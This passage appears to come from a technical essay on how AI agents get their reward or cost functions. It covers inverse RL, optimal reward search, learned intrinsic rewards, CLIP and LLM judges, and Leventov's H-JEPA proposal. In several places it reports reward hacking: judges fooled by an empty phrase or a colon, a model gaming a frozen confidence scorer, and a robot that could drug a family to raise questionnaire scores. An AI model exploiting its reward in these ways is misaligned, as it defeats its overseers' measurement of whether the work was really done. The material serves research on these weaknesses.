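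These were small grid worlds, and Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. They gave the algorithm an exact model of how the environment worked and a hand-written list of features, including one for broken vases. If a robot's model doesn't include dust settling by itself, the robot may infer that Alice wants a dusty vase. The algorithm also treats Alice as noisily rational, so it could take a pile of unwashed dishes as evidence that she likes it there.

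The robot's inference also depends on its estimate of how long she has been acting. If it assumes that she has had 100 steps and sees only two apples in her basket, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples. An overestimate is less harmful when the robot infers what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. Some things people need, such as oxygen in the air, are not the result of anyone's effort, so the method misses them.

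*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-written features with ones learned through self-supervision, and trained networks to reconstruct likely past actions and states. In simulated movement tasks, the new version performed fairly well after seeing a few states from a skilled agent, and sometimes imitated a skill from a single state. But the robot still can't learn to protect vases if its encoder gives broken and intact ones the same representation.

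### What people still supply

| Method | Learns from | Remaining human input |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded states and actions | The features and a model of people's mistakes |
| VIP | Clips of people | A goal image for each task, and about 20 demonstrations per task on the real robot |
| TimeRewarder | Videos of successful attempts | The choice of successful videos, and a success signal from a person or another model |
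| Motion prediction, by Verghese and Atkeson | Videos of people doing a named task | The name of the task and ten demonstrations on the robot |
| RLSP | The state of a room | The features, a model of the room, an estimate of how long people have acted there, and the weight of the inferred reward against the instruction |
| RLSP with learned features | A few states | A simulator and the choice of states |

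In theory, labels could settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Skalse and colleagues also analysed data in which people say which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer. With unlimited comparisons, and errors that follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, a program could determine the reward of every transition that can occur. No amount of recorded behaviour in one environment would make this possible. The result depends heavily on the errors, because their frequency shows how much better one option is, while error-free comparisons would show only which option is better.

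## Costs chosen by outer search or by another trained model

Unlimited human comparisons would be far too expensive, so developers look for less expensive ways to get a cost function. They can try many candidate cost functions and keep the one whose agent does best, or use another trained model in place of human judges.

### The optimal reward problem

Animals are born with hunger, pain and curiosity, although nobody labelled anything for them. Natural selection kept the drives that helped their owners reproduce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this process into a search problem for learning agents. The designer picks a set of environments and a fitness measure F, which scores an agent's whole life. The optimal reward is then

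r* = the reward r with the highest E[F(h)]

where h is the full history of an agent that learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random.

The problem contains two searches. During its life, the agent learns to maximize the reward r and never observes the fitness F. Between lives, an outer program compares candidate rewards by the fitness their agents achieved. In LeCun's design, r corresponds to the negative of the intrinsic cost, and the agent's learned value function corresponds to the critic. The cost can therefore stay immutable while an agent runs, and the outer search chooses it instead of a designer.

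The fitness measure can be something a planner couldn't calculate at every step. For a household robot, it could be the family's answers to a questionnaire after a month. The outer search would then look for a reward that the robot can compute at every step and that leads to good answers.

### An agent that gets a reward for drinking

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between environments but stayed the same throughout each agent's life. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

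The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness measure doesn't include thirst, yet a hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step when it is also thirsty. The agents were rarely free of hunger, so we can learn little about thirst from the second row. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents kept themselves supplied with water but ate too little.

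An agent with unlimited time to explore could learn from the food alone that it needs water, but a single life is limited. Suppose the food is seven steps from the water. The agents' learning rule, Q-learning, updates only the step just taken, so the value of a meal spreads back towards the water by about one step per successful trip. The agent is thirsty again when it arrives on slightly more than half of the trips, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With the penalty, its reward improves as soon as it drinks.

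The small negative rewards also help the agent explore. Its value estimates start close to zero, so an action that has led to a penalty looks worse than one it has never tried. A reward of zero for every hungry state can't have this effect, which is probably why the simplest fitness-based rewards did very poorly.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes more fully a second experiment, in which the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes for the first half of their lives and had learned to open them by the time food appeared.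 Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes led to food.

The reward reflected a fact common to all the environments, that food comes from boxes, while each agent learned where the boxes were in its own environment. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between drives such as hunger and drives such as curiosity. Both exist because they raise fitness, and they differ only in how directly they do so.

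The search needed 216 billion steps to test 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments, with 20,000 steps per life, before the researchers varied the agents' learning rates. A real robot that took ten steps per second would need almost 700 years to take that many.

### Learning the reward by gradient

A program can search faster if it can calculate how a small change in the reward would affect fitness. Sorg and colleagues did this in 2010 for agents that plan, as LeCun's does. They treated the reward as an adjustable part of the planning procedure and improved it by gradient ascent. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach to agents that learn a policy directly.

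Their agent has policy parameters θ and reward parameters η. It adds the learned reward to the reward for the task, and each training round has two steps:

θ′ = θ + α·∇_θ J_total(θ)

∇_η J_task = ∇_θ′ J_task · ∇_η θ′

In the first step, the program updates the policy to increase the sum of both rewards. In the second, it calculates how η affected this update and how the update affected the task reward alone. Suppose θ measures how slowly a robot carries a cup, and η is a bonus for slowness. If raising η by 1 increases θ by 0.1, and each unit of θ raises the task reward by 4, then raising η by 1 raises the task reward by 0.4, so the program increases the bonus.

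The learned reward improved performance in most cases on Atari games and simulated robot bodies. For the games, the researchers tried six weights for the learned reward and four values of another setting, and plotted the best results. The ordinary agent ran with standard settings, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra tuning.

That method adjusts the reward while a single agent learns a single task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a reward over many lives. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the internal reward, which is all it receives from earlier lives. A recurrent network computes the reward from everything the agent has experienced so far, so it can give a bonus for entering a room on the first visit and withdraw it on the tenth.

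In one task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 attempts. A useful reward has to encourage the agent to visit new places until it finds the goal, and then to return there. The researchers reported that their learned rewards captured this sort of exploration and could also prepare an agent for changes in its environment.

An exact gradient would have to pass through thousands of policy updates. The program instead stops after a few updates and uses another network to estimate how much task reward the agent will collect over the rest of its lifetime. This network has the same role in the outer search as the critic has in the planner, and its errors can mislead the search in a similar way.

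Zheng and colleagues also compared learned rewards with learned policies. A new agent can use a policy immediately because it encodes how to act, whereas a reward encodes what to aim for and helps only after further learning. But the rewards still worked when the researchers changed the effects of actions or used a different kind of learner, while transferred policies performed poorly. For example, swapping a robot's left and right motors makes its old policy useless, but a reward for visiting unexplored rooms still applies.

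Later systems have applied outer search to other parts of the problem. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as code. The system trained an agent with each function and returned the results to the language model, which then wrote better ones. These rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used many agents in many environments to search for the learning rule itself. The rule they found outperformed human-designed rules on Atari games, but agents trained with it still pursued each game's built-in score.

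### What the outer search can't decide

People have to choose the fitness measure, and it can have every weakness of a hand-written cost. If a household robot's fitness is measured by the family's answers to a questionnaire, a robot that drugs the family may score very well. People also choose what the reward may depend on. Singh and colleagues left out the agent's location and used their experience with the boxes to pick which values to test.

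The reward that an outer search finds also depends on the training environments. Suppose that in every simulated kitchen, the mugs on the shelf are clean and those in the sink are dirty. A reward for clean mugs and a reward for mugs on the shelf then produce the same fitness, so the outer search cannot distinguish them. In a real kitchen, a robot with the second reward would put dirty mugs on the shelf.

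The agents with two boxes had a similar weakness. Their reward for opening boxes was useful because food always arrived in the second half of their lives. If the boxes stayed empty, the same reward would keep the agents running from box to box until they died.

Outer search also depends on trying agents that behave badly. It can find that injuring people lowers fitness only if some agents injure people, so these agents have to be run in simulation. The simulated people would have to react to pain, fear and pressure as real people do. No such simulator exists, and building one would require much of the knowledge that the search was supposed to replace.

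### Replacing the goal image with a sentence

A designer can avoid the search by using a model that already contains information about what people mean. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks that turn images and sentences into vectors. Its training on captioned pictures from the internet brought each picture close to its own caption. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward. If s is the vector of a camera image and g the vector of a sentence, both of length 1, the reward is

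r = s·g

A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from only the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". But an image vector also describes the floor, the lighting and the style of the picture. Adding a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", therefore gave a line between the two sentences onto which each image could be projected. In a simplified example, the neutral sentence is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (1, 0), where the first component represents kneeling and the second represents the background.

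| Image | Kneeling | Background | Squared distance to the goal | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The projection makes the robot prefer image A to image B, in which it kneels less fully. Without the projection, it would prefer B because B's background is closer to the goal.

The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, but failed completely at crossing its arms and standing on one leg. Of the CLIP versions the researchers tried, only the largest could teach it to kneel. They also had to change the humanoid's surface and the camera angle, because the simulator's standard images didn't look enough like photographs.

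Describing the goal in a sentence avoids one problem with goal images. "A tidy table" doesn't specify where the chair by the window belongs, so the robot has less reason to move it. But similarity to a sentence measures how many steps remain no better than similarity to a picture does, and the robot may still wait behind the wall.

Models like CLIP are also poor at some distinctions that matter for safety rules. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) found that these models often treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, so they may not distinguish "a horse eating grass" from "grass eating a horse". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud and colleagues reported that such models often did no better than chance on sentences with "no" or "not". Many guardrails are negative, such as LeCun's rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, and a judge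 that ignores the negation could reward what the rule forbids.

Newer vision-language models can also answer questions about several images. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) asked a model which of two images was closer to the written goal, then trained a reward on the answers. Ma and colleagues (2024) asked a model to estimate how complete a task was in each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising numbers regardless of what the frames showed, so the researchers shuffled them to make the model look at their content.

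LeCun's planner can't use such a judge directly because it predicts latent representations, while the judge needs images. A developer could train a small network C to predict the judge's score J from the representation:

L = (C(Enc(x)) − J(x))²

This is Byrnes's classifier with a model in place of the paid raters. Using a model makes ratings cheap enough to collect millions, and the program can collect new ones after every update of the encoder.

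### Language models as judges

Language-model developers have gone furthest in replacing human raters. The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, and the training had two stages:

1. The model answered harmful requests, criticized its own answers by the principles and rewrote them. The developers then trained it on the rewritten answers.
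2. The model produced pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that fitted a given principle better. These choices trained a second network, whose score became the reward.

A model made the harmlessness comparisons, but people still made the helpfulness ones. The judging model had also learned from human writing. The method therefore reduced human labelling and moved people's main influence from thousands of ratings to a page of principles that anyone can read and dispute.

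In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured how well LLM judges agreed with people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. However, the judges also made systematic errors. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Weaker judges usually preferred an answer that had been lengthened with reworded versions of its own points. Some models also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to confirm this.

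Those models are now several generations old, and developers can reduce some of the biases, for example by asking for each verdict with the answers in both orders. High agreement on one collection of examples is still weak evidence of agreement on harder ones. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer collection of comparisons, than on its predecessor. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judges that had to compare an answer with the correct solution often accepted an empty phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", or even a single colon. Such answers would hardly ever appear in ordinary comparisons, but an agent trained against the judge would be rewarded for producing them.

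A language model given an accurate description of Byrnes's drugged patients would very probably give the situation a bad score, because people have written a great deal about addiction and consent. This is an advantage over a weighted average of five ratings, but it depends on the description. If the agent's own representation provides only "patients smiling, thanking the robot", the model's score can't take the drugs into account.

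### Rewards a model generates from itself

Some developers remove the separate judge and compute a reward from the model's own answers. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues had a language model answer the same question many times, treated the most frequent answer as correct, and gave every matching answer a reward of 1. This more than tripled a small model's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition, without access to the solutions.

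Suppose that training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most frequent at the start.

| Answers before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% correct, the rest spread over 12 different errors | 40% | 100% |
| 40% correct, 50% with the same error, 10% with others | 40% | 0% |

The vote helps when errors are scattered, as they often are in arithmetic, but does harm when the model has a consistent misconception. Errors about what people want are probably more often consistent, since a model that misunderstands consent is likely to misunderstand it the same way every time.

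Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses the model's confidence instead. At each word, it measures how far the model's predicted probabilities p are from a uniform distribution U:

confidence = average over words of KL(U ‖ p)

With only two possible words, the confidence score is 0 when both are equally probable and 0.51 when one has a probability of 90%. The score is the same whichever word is correct. Training on confidence still worked about as well on mathematics problems as training on correct solutions, and it transferred better to programming.

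One of their tests is directly relevant to LeCun's fixed cost. When a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending an easy, already solved problem to its answer. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model. Fixing a cost prevents the agent from rewriting it, but also makes it easier for the agent to learn to exploit it.

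The success of these methods seems to suggest that a model can teach itself to reason. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no useful information. The table shows the model's gains, in percentage points, on 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the majority | 27.1 |
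| Answers that matched an incorrect solution | 24.1 |
| Random answers, chosen without looking at them | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward can't teach mathematics because it is unrelated to whether an answer is right. The researchers traced its effect to the training procedure, which limits how much each update can change an answer's probability. This limit happened to strengthen behaviour that was already common. Qwen often wrote out its reasoning as program code, and these answers were more often correct. Training raised their share from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models lacked this habit and mostly gained little or nothing from the spurious rewards.

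*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Mingqi Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a further explanation. Qwen could often complete the benchmark's questions when given only their beginnings, so it had probably seen them during its original training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved performance.

Given these results, a higher score is poor evidence that a model learned anything from the reward. Majority votes and confidence may still be useful, since both can bring out an ability that a model uses inconsistently. Researchers who claim that a self-generated reward works should compare it with a random one, on several families of models and on problems that none of the models has seen.

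Confidence is an especially risky objective for an agent in the physical world. A robot rewarded for being sure of its predictions could earn that reward by staying in a quiet room, the same failure as in surprise minimization. A self-generated signal also cannot supply a preference the agent has never learned. If nothing in its training indicated that people mind scratches on a table, the agent cannot find this out by voting among its own answers, however many it generates.

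### Leventov's exemplary actor

A language model could also teach the agent to plan, rather than judging the agent's results. *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (Leventov, 2023) proposes a theoretical design for this, without experiments.

The teacher, which he calls the exemplary actor, is a powerful language model with scientific tools and a library of approved textbooks on subjects such as ethics, rationality and physics. Given a description of a situation, it drafts and explains a plan. It then critiques and revises the draft using each textbook in turn, until no textbook leads to further changes. The teacher can generate unlimited training data by doing this for imaginary situations.

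The student is a hierarchical JEPA, whose plans consist of latent states and actions. Leventov treats each plan as the hidden cause of a written one, and trains GFlowNets to translate in both directions. These networks learn to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a reward. If a plan x has energy E(x), its probability is proportional to e^(−E(x)), so a plan with an energy of 1 appears about seven times as often as one with an energy of 3. The program doesn't need a formula for the energy because it learns from examples of good plans. The usual JEPA training keeps the student's predictions tied to what its sensors record.

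The student can then produce plans directly, and Leventov removes the cost module from the levels of the hierarchy that work this way. He considers LeCun's sum of costs unsuitable for moral decisions. Designers typically give the agent's own destruction an infinite cost, so no benefit to others could justify the agent sacrificing itself. In his version, the teacher receives the robot's technical specifications along with the textbooks, and weighs the robot's needs against everything else in its reasoning. He also rejects his earlier Altruism Controller, which compared the social and self-serving terms, as unprincipled. A new monitor would instead trigger more careful planning when a plan seems more likely to fail than is usual for the situation.

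An agent without a cost module still needs a cost. The teacher's preferences become part of the networks that generate plans, where no one can read a weight or add a guardrail. In LeCun's design, a designer can at least look in the cost module for a specific rule, such as the one about kitchen knives.

Leventov raises most of the other objections himself. The method assumes that the teacher already behaves well, and he concedes that this may seem to just move the problem into the language model. It also assumes that repeated criticism makes plans conform to the textbooks, which he doubts. The ethics textbook could also lead the teacher to recommend doing nothing whenever it finds no acceptable way to succeed.

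The cost of training is another obstacle. Leventov guesses that training the teacher, a language model, would take about a billion dollars' worth of computation. The student might take orders of magnitude more, so training it might become feasible only five to ten years after the teacher exists. The student could plan perhaps ten times as fast as the teacher, but updating it would require retraining, whereas a developer can improve the teacher by replacing a textbook.

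The student can't train its successors either, because it lacks the language model's ability to criticize and revise. Developers would have to keep the language model, which someone could steal and retrain for harmful purposes. The student could also be misused, because a person with direct access to its networks could ask for a defence against a terrorist with a biological weapon, then learn from the explanation how such a weapon might be made. If developers trained the student never to think about such attacks, it couldn't help prevent them.

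Translating plans into text also doesn't guarantee that people will understand them. The student might learn to attach a convincing explanation to almost any plan, including a self-serving one. Leventov expects the GFlowNet training to counteract this, and suggests using the teacher's rejected drafts as examples of what to avoid. These drafts would only cover faults that the teacher had detected.

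He ends up doubting his own proposal. It would be worthwhile only if language models became capable and trustworthy enough to serve as teachers, yet still lacked something essential that an agent can learn only from its sensors. He considers this combination rather unlikely. LeCun would presumably accept the second condition, but he proposes a JEPA mainly because he doesn't expect language models to meet the first.
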